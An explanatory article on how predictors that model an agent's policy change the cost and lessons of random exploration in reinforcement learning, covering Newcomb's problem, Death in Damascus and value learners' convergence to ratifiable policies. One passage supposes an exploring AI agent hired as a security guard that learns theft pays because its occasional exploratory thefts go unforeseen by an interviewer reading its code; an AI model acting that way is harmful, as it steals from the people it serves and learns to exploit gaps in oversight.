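# Predictors and opponents that penalize or exploit randomizing agents

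## Why agents explore, and what changes when the environment models them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. It finds out what an action brings only by taking it, so an agent that always repeats what has worked so far can miss something better. Designers therefore make many agents act at random now and then. In most settings the agent loses little reward this way, and what it learns makes up for the loss. The effects are harder to judge when the environment contains a predictor, which forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast. The predictor may be a driver who has met the same model of self-driving car before, or a program with access to the agent's source code. It can respond to the random actions themselves, or just to the fact that the agent takes them, and exploring then changes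 the rewards the agent is trying to measure.

An agent picks its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in each situation. Any other policy is randomized, and the action it produces on a given occasion is called the draw. The distinction between policy and draw matters for much of what follows, because a predictor may know the policy without knowing the draw.

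### A two-armed bandit in numbers

The simplest setting for exploration is the bandit, a repeated choice among options, called arms, in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Suppose that arm A pays one dollar with probability 0.5 and arm B pays one dollar with probability 0.6. The agent does not know these numbers. For each arm it keeps an estimate, the average of what that arm has paid so far, and after the nth pull of an arm it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the surprise:

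new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / n

Suppose the agent tries each arm once, and A pays but B does not, which happens one time in five (0.5 × 0.4). Its estimates are then 1 for A and 0 for B. If it always takes the arm with the higher estimate, it pulls A again. Over the following rounds A's average falls towards 0.5, but it never reaches 0, because the first dollar stays in the average. B's estimate stays at 0, because the agent never pulls B again. The agent therefore pulls the worse arm forever and loses ten cents a round on average.

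Forced exploration can get a stuck agent out of this situation. It is any rule that makes an agent take actions it does not currently think best, at some minimum rate. The best-known such rule is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. An exploration round is one in which the rule, rather than the agent's estimate, picks the action. If epsilon is 0.1 and the random choice is equally likely to be either arm, the agent pulls each arm in at least 5% of rounds on average, whatever its estimates. In 1,000 rounds it pulls B about 50 times or more, and after 50 pulls B's average typically lies within about 0.07 of the true 0.6. The agent eventually learns that B pays more. From then on it takes B in 95% of rounds and earns 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.595 dollars a round. Exploring forever costs it half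 a cent a round, while the stuck agent loses ten cents a round.

Even the half cent is avoidable. The agent can let epsilon shrink, provided that it shrinks slowly enough for the agent never to stop trying each arm. With epsilon equal to 1/t in round t, the agent can expect about 7 exploration rounds in the first thousand and about 14 in the first million. The total grows without limit while the cost per round goes to zero. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents of this sort by default. (Their version gives the whole of epsilon to the actions that the agent does not rate highest, so with two arms their 0.05 matches the 0.1 used here.)

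In the bandit, randomizing is useful only for learning. A policy that pulls B with probability p earns on average 0.5 + 0.1p dollars a round, which is highest at p = 1. Bell and colleagues note that every Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, also has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that already knew its environment could therefore stop randomizing without losing any reward.

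### Agents that can predict their own choices

A second reason for forced exploration, unrelated to noisy rewards, comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. But suppose the agent can inspect its own program and becomes certain that it will take the five. To compare its options, it must work out what it would get given that it takes the ten. The usual calculation divides the probability that it takes the ten and gets a given sum by the probability that it takes the ten. Both are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Nothing in the agent's probabilities rules out the belief that taking the ten would bring it nothing, and an agent with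 that belief takes the five, as it expected.

An agent can even prove such a belief. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

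Demski and Garrabrant call such a mistake a spurious counterfactual, a wrong belief about an untaken action that survives because it keeps the agent from taking that action. They concede that their example is slightly rigged, since its agent treats the ten only as a default. An agent that looks for short proofs first and then takes whichever action comes out better does take the ten. The problem returns when the environment is harder to predict, because the proof of the actions' real payoffs grows longer while the spurious proof hardly does.

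Experience alone does not solve the problem either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that runs a market of traders to assign improving probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own future outputs. One trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the ten, if taken, would be worth less than the five. The market cancels this bet whenever the agent does not take the ten. The agent follows the market and takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and places the same bet in the next round. The agent stuck on arm A is in much the same position, except that its low opinion of B came from at least one real pull, whereas here a low opinion of the ten can survive without any evidence.

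Epsilon-exploration supplies the missing data by making the agent take the ten in a small share of rounds. Some of the conditional bets then settle, and the trader loses money because it was wrong. Garrabrant's agent converges to taking the ten in all but a fraction epsilon of rounds.

It matters that the agent really takes the action. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, one reader asks whether giving every action a minimum probability in the market would be enough. Another answers that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point with an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. That possibility gives the right-hand path a positive probability, so the division works, but the result describes how a damaged agent would fare there, which is a poor reason to go left.

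The agent itself must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could tell when it was not about to explore, it could treat the results of its exploration rounds as a separate case and ignore them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as one possible rule, that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

Agents may not always need exploration for this purpose. Commenters on Garrabrant's post point out that a logical inductor that assigns probability 1 to whatever it has already proved can solve the five-and-ten problem without exploring. This helps only when the agent can prove what its actions lead to. When it has to generalize from experience, Demski and Garrabrant see no guarantee that its beliefs about untaken actions will be realistic unless it explores.

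### The assumption behind both uses

Both uses of exploration assume that an action has the same consequences whether the agent takes it at random or on purpose. This is true for the bandit. Arm B gives a reward with probability 0.6 regardless of why the agent pulled it, so the agent can apply what it learned in exploration rounds to all the others.

Garrabrant observes that an agent forced to explore may take an action either because it expects the most from it or because the exploration rule picked it. The two cases may differ in something trivial, such as computing time, but also in how well others can foresee the action, which can determine the outcome. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft in an exploration round may go well for the agent, since the interviewer may not foresee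 it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If the agent stole habitually, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. An agent that judged theft by the thefts it committed while exploring would therefore learn to expect good results from stealing.

Bell and colleagues give a more practical example. In a trial, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful days bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer journeys, and the trial presumably favours the careful style. The maker then puts many cars on the road that all drive carefully. Other drivers cut in more often once they learn that these cars give way. Journeys become much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety gain disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of real drivers bullying timid self-driving cars.

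In an ordinary bandit, the expected reward is a function r(a) of the action a. In a Newcomblike decision process, as Bell and colleagues define it, rewards or transitions also depend on the policy π, so the expected reward is r(a, π). An exploration round under π gives the agent a sample of r(a, π), but the agent needs to know r(a, π′), where π′ is the policy of routinely taking a. Exploration can therefore mislead the agent, because the two values need not be close.

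An ordinary predictor can create this dependence. Bell and colleagues argue that programs can draw pseudorandom numbers that outsiders cannot guess, but that anyone with the source code can learn the odds, either by reading the code or by running it many times to estimate them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, that markets and institutions also form expectations about an agent and respond to them. Still, in most real settings, probably only part of the environment behaves this way. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts to what the car does without forming expectations about its policy.

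### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Two problems from philosophy isolate the dependence on policy, with opposite implications. The physicist William Newcomb devised one, Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

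| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Nozick laid out the case for each choice again in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The money is either in the box or not, and either way the agent gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes. Yet agents that take both almost always find the opaque box empty. If the forecast is right with probability q, one-boxers average 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so one-boxers do better once q exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Aryal and colleagues use prizes of 10 and 1 instead of a million and a thousand, and find a threshold of 0.55. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured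 both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and it recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change a forecast already made. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because it ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent takes them.

The two camps disagree less about policies than about acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, while holding that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in place. A designer who fixes an agent's policy before the predictor examines it is choosing at the earlier stage, when making the agent a predictable one-boxer is worth close to a million dollars.

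Exploration gives a misleading picture of this environment. Suppose an agent nearly always one-boxes but takes both boxes in one exploration round that the predictor fails to foresee. It collects $1,001,000 in that round, whereas an agent whose settled policy is to take both boxes collects $1,000. This example assumes that the predictor tolerates some randomness. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random.

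In Death in Damascus, being predictable harms the agent. Gibbard and Harper (1978) took the problem from an old tale in which a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and Death finds him there, because the appointment had always been for Aleppo. In the decision-theoretic version, Death's appointment book is compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. If he settles on Damascus, he has reason to think that he would be safer in Aleppo, and vice versa. Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows it, so neither plan is ratifiable.

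Tossing a coin can help the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gives him a stable choice, assuming that Death cannot foresee how the coin lands. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the man's policy but not the draw, and goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. If the man is in Damascus with probability p, he survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero for both deterministic policies and reaches its maximum of one half at p = 1/2. His best policy is therefore to randomize, even though he has nothing left to learn about his environment. In an ordinary Markov decision process, he would never need to do so.

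An agent that must explore to learn may face either kind of predictor, and may not know which. How much reward does it lose by exploring, and how much of what it learns is wrong? Can it hide its exploration from a predictor that examines its program or its past behavior? When would it do better with a deterministic policy?

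## What exploration costs against four kinds of predictor

How much an agent loses by exploring depends on what the predictor knows about the agent's random choices and how it uses that knowledge. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's boxes decides by tossing a coin. *How to formalize predictors*, an online forum post, lists three possibilities for what the predictor might know: only that the odds are 50:50, a forecast (such as "one-boxing") drawn at random with the same odds as the choice, or a forecast that always matches the choice.

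Each possibility corresponds to a kind of predictor. A distribution-reading predictor knows the agent's action probabilities but not which action is drawn. A sampling predictor runs the agent's policy separately and uses the resulting action, a second independent draw, as its forecast. A draw-seeing predictor always forecasts the action actually drawn.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. An opponent that knows only these probabilities gains no advantage, while one that sees which move the program has drawn wins every game. A sampling opponent would run the program once and play whatever beats the result, but the program draws again in the real game, so this opponent wins only a third of the time.

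The timing of the random choice also matters. In another of their examples, the program's owner picks at random among three programs, each of which always plays one fixed move. Anyone who reads the chosen program then knows the move. By the same logic, a learning agent whose exploration rounds are already written into its code is deterministic to someone who reads that code, while an agent that consults a random device at the last moment is not.

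The kind of predictor an agent faces therefore depends partly on the agent's source of randomness. One commenter on the forum post imagines a predictor that can compute the motion of the tossing hand and the surrounding air. It would foresee an ordinary coin toss but could only sample the outcome of a quantum one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could copy a human chooser perfectly, even in principle, but that copying a program on a digital computer is easy. A predictor could learn the program's choice in advance by running the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine. The copy would reproduce any pseudorandom numbers the program computes from its own stored state, so the predictor would see the actual draw. The copy would give only a sample if the numbers came from outside hardware.

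Philosophers have also imagined predictors that can foresee people's random choices. The chooser in Leslie (1991) has faced Newcomb's boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding "as randomly as I could". Each time, the opaque box has held a note from a "Professor Laplace" who foresaw the choice.

### Nozick's rule against randomizing

In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the chooser will "consciously randomize". His examples were flipping a coin and choosing according to whether the next object the chooser happens to see is blue. In Gardner's column five years later, Nozick applied the rule to anyone the being expects to base the choice "on some random event".

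The endnote gives no reason for the rule, but the problem needs a rule like it. The being is supposed to be right almost always, and if it cannot foresee the toss of a fair coin, it will be right only half the time about people who choose by tossing one.

Randomizing could stop Newcomb's problem from dividing evidential and causal decision theory even if the predictor's record stayed good. Neal supposes that half of all choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It forecasts the more likely action each time and is right in 80% of cases, far above the 50.05% at which evidential decision theory starts to favour one box. But a chooser who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full, and the outcome of the random choice gives no further evidence about its contents.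 Both theories therefore value taking both boxes at 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Nozick's rule preserves the disagreement by making randomizing nearly worthless.

What counts as consciously randomizing is less clear. Neal mentions a chooser who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Nothing about this is random, and anyone who knows the number can do the sum, but the chooser doesn't know the result beforehand. This looks much like Nozick's blue object. Someone who has no preference and just picks, swayed by an unconscious bias, is not consciously randomizing, though that choice may be harder to predict. The rule seems to depend more on the chooser's procedure than on how predictable the choice is. Dropping "consciously", as the 1974 version does, leaves other cases open. In another of Neal's examples, a choice may depend on whether a pencil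 lead breaks during a calculation, even though the chooser didn't intend it to.

The wording also fits an exploring program awkwardly, because its designer decided that it should randomize and it nearly always takes the action it rates highest. Nozick sets no minimum probability for randomizing, so on a strict reading a one-in-a-million chance of two-boxing leaves the box empty, just as a fair coin would. The calculations below use that strict reading.

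Neal thinks Nozick's rule is unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that empties the box if the chooser's reasoning involves logarithms. The Alignment Forum's page on *Newcomb's Problem* objects that the rule violates "algorithm-independence", presumably the principle that an agent's payoff should depend on what it chooses and not on how it chooses. The page instead supposes that the predictor can foresee coin tosses, which makes it draw-seeing. Neal would allow randomizing and require only that the predictor's overall chance of being right stay the same whatever the chooser knows, including the odds the chooser has settled on. For an agent that explores, the difference between a draw-seeing predictor and one that follows Nozick's rule is nearly a million dollars a round.

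### The cost of two-boxing one time in a hundred

Suppose an agent normally one-boxes but takes both boxes with probability epsilon = 0.01. (Epsilon is the chance of two-boxing, not of exploring.) If it never explored, all four predictors would fill the opaque box and the agent would earn $1,000,000 every time.

Against a sampling predictor, the separate run of the policy comes out as one-boxing with probability 0.99, so the opaque box is full 99% of the time. The agent collects the extra 1,000 dollars in the 1% of rounds in which it takes both boxes. Its average is

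0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars,

which is 9,990 dollars less than it would earn without exploring. The sum is the same against a draw-seeing predictor. The box is again full 99% of the time, and the agent again takes both boxes 1% of the time. An average depends only on these two frequencies, and not on whether the empty boxes turn up in the same rounds as the two-boxing.

Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty in every round because the agent randomizes. The agent earns $1,000 in one round out of a hundred, an average of $10 a round.

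The payoff against a distribution-reading predictor depends on the rule it uses to act on the odds. Suppose it fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not. An agent that one-boxes 99% of the time then always finds the box full and averages $1,000,010 a round, $10 more than if it never explored.

| Predictor | Opaque box is full when | Average payoff | Change due to exploring | Average when taking one box | Average when taking both |
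|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | a separate run of the policy one-boxes | 990,010 | −9,990 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Draw-seeing | the agent actually one-boxes | 990,010 | −9,990 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Nozick's | the agent is sure to one-box | 10 | −999,990 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distribution-reading | one-boxing is likelier than not | 1,000,010 | +10 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

The last two columns show what the agent could learn from its own rounds. These lessons are very different for the sampling and draw-seeing predictors, even though exploring costs the agent the same amount against both. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent can expect to take both boxes 100 times. Against the draw-seeing predictor, it gets 1,000 dollars each time it does so and a million each time it takes one box, so it would correctly infer that two-boxing is much worse. Against the sampling predictor, about 99 of the 100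 two-boxings pay 1,001,000 dollars. The predictor still leaves about 100 boxes empty, but about 99 of them fall in rounds in which the agent takes one box and gets nothing. An agent that attributed each loss to the action it took in that round would blame one-boxing for losses caused by its exploring.

Two-boxing looks exactly 1,000 dollars better than one-boxing against the sampling predictor and every other predictor in the table except the draw-seeing one, because these predictors fix the contents of the box without reference to the draw. Yet an agent that switched permanently to two-boxing would earn 1,000 dollars a round against all four. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner that repeats actions followed by high rewards in the past ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. What such a learner does here therefore depends on whether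 the predictions it faces are correlated with its draws.

Against the sampling and draw-seeing predictors, the expected loss is 999,000 × epsilon dollars per round, so the agent can make it as small as it likes by exploring less. If its chance of two-boxing shrinks as 1/t, like epsilon in the bandit example, it loses about 7.5 million dollars over the first thousand rounds, out of a possible billion. Against Nozick's predictor, the same agent earns only about 7,500 dollars in total. Unless it stops exploring altogether, exploring less often slightly reduces its earnings, because it collects the 1,000 dollars less often.

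A distribution-reading predictor can also behave like a sampling one. Neal mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor reads the chooser's probability of one-boxing and fills the box with that probability. The exploring agent then finds the box full in 99% of rounds, whichever action it draws, and averages 990,010 dollars. Neal points out that evidential and causal decision theory still disagree under this rule, but that the predictor may be right only half the time, as it would be if the chooser tossed a fair coin.

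### Rules that leave no best policy

A predictor that reads exact odds can also follow rules under which no policy is best. *How to formalize predictors* gives the example of a predictor that fills the box unless the probability of two-boxing is exactly 1. If the agent takes both boxes with probability q, it averages 1,000,000 + 1,000q dollars for any q below 1, because the box is always full. This is 1,000,900 dollars at q = 0.9 and 1,000,990 at q = 0.99. The agent can always do better by raising q slightly, as long as q stays below 1. At q = 1 the box is empty and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

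The trouble comes from the jump at q = 1. If the payoff varied continuously as q ran from 0 to 1, with both ends included, it would have a maximum. With a jump, a maximum may still exist, but it is not guaranteed. Nozick's rule also has a jump, from a million dollars at epsilon = 0 to almost nothing just above it, but there the best policy is never to randomize. With the predictor that fills the box when one-boxing is likelier than not, whether a best policy exists depends on what happens at exactly 50:50. If a tie leaves the box empty, the agent can get as close as it likes to 1,000,500 dollars without reaching it. If a tie fills the box, a fair coin is the best policy and earns exactly that amount.

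Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who can read the other's odds before responding breaks ties in the other's favor. They admit that a real player might strategically do the opposite, but note that the other could generally counter this by shifting its odds very slightly. That seems right about the money, since an agent with q = 0.99999 comes within a cent of the bound against the predictor that fills the box unless two-boxing is certain. But that agent relies on the predictor to measure its odds to five decimal places, and it loses a million dollars if the predictor rounds 0.99999 up to 1. A learner that kept raising q in small steps would increase its average payoff each time until q reached 1.

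### The case for a predictor that samples

*How to formalize predictors* gives two objections to letting the predictor read exact odds. One is the missing optimum. The other is that the game tree, the diagram of everything that could happen, becomes unreasonably large because it needs a branch for every possible set of odds. A predictor that sees the draw has to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use, as well as the agent's own reasoning. The post treats this as too much to require, so sampling is the remaining option.

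Sampling also simplifies the analysis by removing the predictor. The problem then has one player, who makes the same decision twice without being able to tell the occasions apart. One decision determines whether the opaque box is filled, and the other determines which boxes the player takes. If the player one-boxes with probability p, the average payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Sampling also clarifies the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, where it is otherwise hard to say what the predictor forecasts. The predictor samples what the agent does on seeing both boxes full.

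Neal reaches a similar result from the chooser's side. Neal holds that if the predictor simulates a person's thoughts in detail, the simulation is conscious, and a chooser cannot know whether they are the person or the simulation. With even odds on each, taking only one box costs 1,000 dollars if the chooser is real and puts a million in the box if the chooser is simulated. The expected gain is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Unlike the single-player game, this argument depends on a contested view of consciousness and on simulated choosers caring how much money the real one gets.

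Another argument in the comments is that a predictor can sample more than once and so learn the approximate odds without the infinite precision that caused the problem. The mathematics supports this. With any fixed number of samples and a majority vote, the chance of a full box is a polynomial in p, so the payoff has no jumps and a best policy always exists.

The best policy need not be deterministic. In Neal's three-sample case, the box is full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the probability of one-boxing. The best policy takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times and earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. The gain is trivial, but it shows that a sampling predictor can reward a little randomness.

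In this setting, extra samples also lower the cost of exploring, because they make the predictor less likely to mistake a rare action for the agent's usual one. Suppose an agent takes both boxes 1% of the time. A predictor that follows the majority of three samples wrongly predicts two-boxing only when at least two of them come out that way, with probability 0.000298. The agent averages 999,712 dollars, so exploring costs it 288 dollars, compared with 9,990 dollars under a single sample. With five samples, it averages about 15 cents more than an agent that never explores.

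One commenter on the forum post rejects most of its case against reading odds. The commenter argues that a good decision theory may still have to handle a problem that is cumbersome to write down, and that there are more compact representations than a tree. They also argue that a theory doesn't have to name a best option every time. It could rank the options correctly and accept that some rankings have no top, or theorists could restrict themselves to problems that have an optimum. The commenter responds with a joke to the complaint that seeing the draw makes the predictor work too hard. They grant some force to the practical point that it is easy to build an agent whose draws nobody can foresee, but would still like a theory that doesn't rely on it. The post's author replies that they simply like game theory, where players can have private randomness and equilibria exist, and concedes that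 others may not find this a strong argument.

The objections seem sound, though limited. Sampling is the tidiest model, but that is weak evidence about which predictors an agent will meet, and a predictor with the agent's source code may be able to determine the exact probabilities of its choices. Another commenter suggests stating in each problem which kind of predictor is meant and checking whether the answer changes with the predictor. Judging by the table above, it often will.

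### Exploiting a threshold

If a predictor responds to the more likely action, an agent can randomize for profit as well as for learning. The narrator of *Cheating Omega*, another forum post, plans to toss two quantum coins after Omega (the usual name for Newcomb's predictor) has set up the boxes. If both land tails, the narrator takes both boxes, and otherwise only the opaque one. The probability of one-boxing is 75%, so Omega's best prediction is one-boxing, and it fills the opaque box. The plan averages 0.75 × 1,000,000 + 0.25 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,250 dollars. As the probability of one-boxing falls toward 50%, the average approaches 1,000,500 dollars.

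The gain persists even if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega forecasts the likelier action but reverses its forecast 1% of the time, one-boxing earns 990,000 dollars and flipping the two coins earns 990,250. If Omega reverses 49.9% of its forecasts, one-boxing earns 501,000 dollars, flipping the two coins earns 501,250 and two-boxing earns 500,000. Flipping the coins always earns 250 dollars more than one-boxing because it never changes which action is likelier.

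A sampling predictor, however, would find two-boxing in a quarter of its runs, and the plan would average only 750,250 dollars. In the post's comic sequel, Omega admits that it guessed by quantum coin and that it destroys the universe whenever the guess is wrong. The guess matches the draw in any universe that survives, so the survivors in effect face a draw-seeing predictor. The narrator recalculates, also gets 750,250 dollars, and takes one box.

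Commenters propose several ways for Omega to defend itself. One cites Nozick's endnote. Another would have Omega leave the box empty unless the chooser is certain to one-box, but lowers the requirement to 99.95% after a reply that nobody is certain to, since anyone might die before choosing. At that threshold a chooser can gain at most 50 cents by randomizing, but the agent that explores 1% of the time falls below it and averages 10 dollars, as it does under Nozick's rule. Exploring can thus cost almost nothing or almost everything depending on the threshold a distribution-reading predictor uses, which the agent may have no way of knowing. Under a gentler proposal, Omega would remove a share of the money equal to the probability of two-boxing. The exploring agent would find 990,000 dollars in the box every time and lose 9,990 on average. The post's author objects that Omega may only fill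 the box or leave it empty.

The paper also notes that the trick may not work repeatedly. Omega is right about a two-coin chooser only 75% of the time, so if many people toss coins, its record will get worse and later choosers will have less reason to trust its predictions. Omega could punish coin-tossers by predicting that they will two-box, but this would make its record even worse.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse a game in which this kind of exploitation defeats itself. Alice can lend money to Bob, who acts through a program, or walk away, in which case neither gains anything. If she lends and the program cooperates, each gains 20,000 dollars. If it defects, Bob takes 100,000 dollars from her. Before deciding, she can pay 2,000 dollars to learn the program's probability of cooperating. She would lend to a program that always cooperates, but also to one that cooperates 99% of the time,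 which earns Bob more. By the same reasoning, Bob would lower the probability to about 83.5%, just above the point at which lending stops being worthwhile for her. Alice would then expect to gain only about 200 dollars from lending, far less than the cost of reading the program, so she does not read it. Without that check, Bob would do best with a program that always defects. In the only equilibrium, Alice walks away and Bob gains nothing.

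If Alice could pay to see the program's random draw instead of its odds of cooperating, there would be an equilibrium in which both she and Bob profited. Reading the odds can also help them both if she has a more cautious way to lend, which earns each of them 10,000 dollars if the program cooperates and loses her 25,000 if it defects. She prefers the cautious loan once the program cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob does worse with that loan, so he has a reason not to lower the odds past that point, and both can profit if reading the program costs little enough.

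## What value learners conclude when rewards depend on their policy

An agent that explores 1% of the time but otherwise keeps one-boxing loses about $10,000 a round against a sampling predictor. But if two-boxing does better in its exploration rounds, a learning agent may start to two-box on purpose, and it then loses almost the whole million, however rarely it explores.

Bell and colleagues study this problem for value learners, a standard type of reinforcement learning agent. A value learner estimates the reward it can expect from each action in each state, or situation, it may be in. These estimates are called Q-values. The bandit agent with its running averages is the simplest example of a value learner.

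The environment is a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and state transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Bell and colleagues define both even for actions that the policy never takes, so one can ask what a self-driving car with a policy of always driving cautiously would gain from a single aggressive turn.

Game theory can describe some of these situations, but it assumes that the other players choose their best response. Bell and colleagues want to allow for drivers who reason badly about rare disasters and know only roughly how the car behaves. They mostly assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only a little. They consider this realistic for predictors that estimate the agent's odds by running its code, though the assumption excludes Nozick's rule.

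### A Newcomb problem for learners

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a sampling predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole pays

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

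| Probability of one-boxing | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Average of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

Two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing at every value of p, but a policy that two-boxes more often earns less overall. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy and shifts towards the better one will therefore two-box more often. It finds the same advantage under each new policy and keeps shifting, until it earns close to 5 when it could have earned 10.

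This loss is separate from the direct loss from exploration rounds. An agent that one-boxes in all but 1% of rounds earns 9.95, so exploring reduces its reward by 0.05. An agent that has learned to two-box, and explores by one-boxing 1% of the time, earns 5.05, so learning to two-box reduces its reward by a further 4.90. If the agent explores with probability epsilon, the direct loss is 5 × epsilon and the loss from learning to two-box is 5 − 10 × epsilon. As epsilon goes to zero, the direct loss disappears and the other rises to 5. Exploring slightly raises the reward of an agent that already two-boxes, because the predictor occasionally forecasts one-boxing.

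The agent's mistake is to choose a new policy using estimates made under its current one. More data would not correct this, because the estimates are already accurate for the current policy.

Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. The average reward then depends only on the action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, so a value learner can find the best action in the usual way. They consider their own version more realistic for AI programs, because a program's action probabilities are easier to learn than the outcome of each random draw.

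Learners did do well in one experiment where their random draws were predictable. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents 25 test environments that can run copies of the agent, along with a version of Newcomb's problem. In the Newcomb version, the environment trains a copy of the agent on the same experience as the original and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. Standard learning agents quickly learned to one-box. The paper recommends testing agents whose identically trained copies act alike, for instance because they all read their random numbers from one list prepared in advance. For such an agent, the environment acts as a predictor that sees its random draws, so two-boxing pays only 1,000 dollars even when the agent does it just to explore.

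### Where a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues' central theorem is that an agent meeting two conditions can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The first condition is that, as time goes on, the agent almost always takes an action it rates highest or very nearly highest. The second is that, if its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true expected rewards under that policy.

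The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent's policy converges to one that still takes some action A, although action B would give more reward under that policy. The Q-values approach the true values, so the agent eventually rates B above A. Because it also takes its highest-rated action more and more reliably, it stops taking A, which contradicts the assumption.

The second condition is easy to meet. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning, probably the best-known value-learning method, meets it in any continuous Newcomblike decision process if the agent tries every action infinitely often and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. Two close relatives, SARSA and Expected SARSA, do too.

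Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the Newcomb bandit, so these agents cannot converge to the best policy there. The loss can be much larger in other environments. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between two actions. Both carry a penalty of 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also gives a reward of 1. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5. However, under any policy, the first action's reward is 1 higher than the second's, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take the first action, which gives a reward of −24.

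In some environments, ratifiable policies are also optimal. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays the best response to it, every ratifiable policy maximizes the agent's guaranteed payoff. Bell and colleagues report that some value learners learn to play each move with equal probability in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities.

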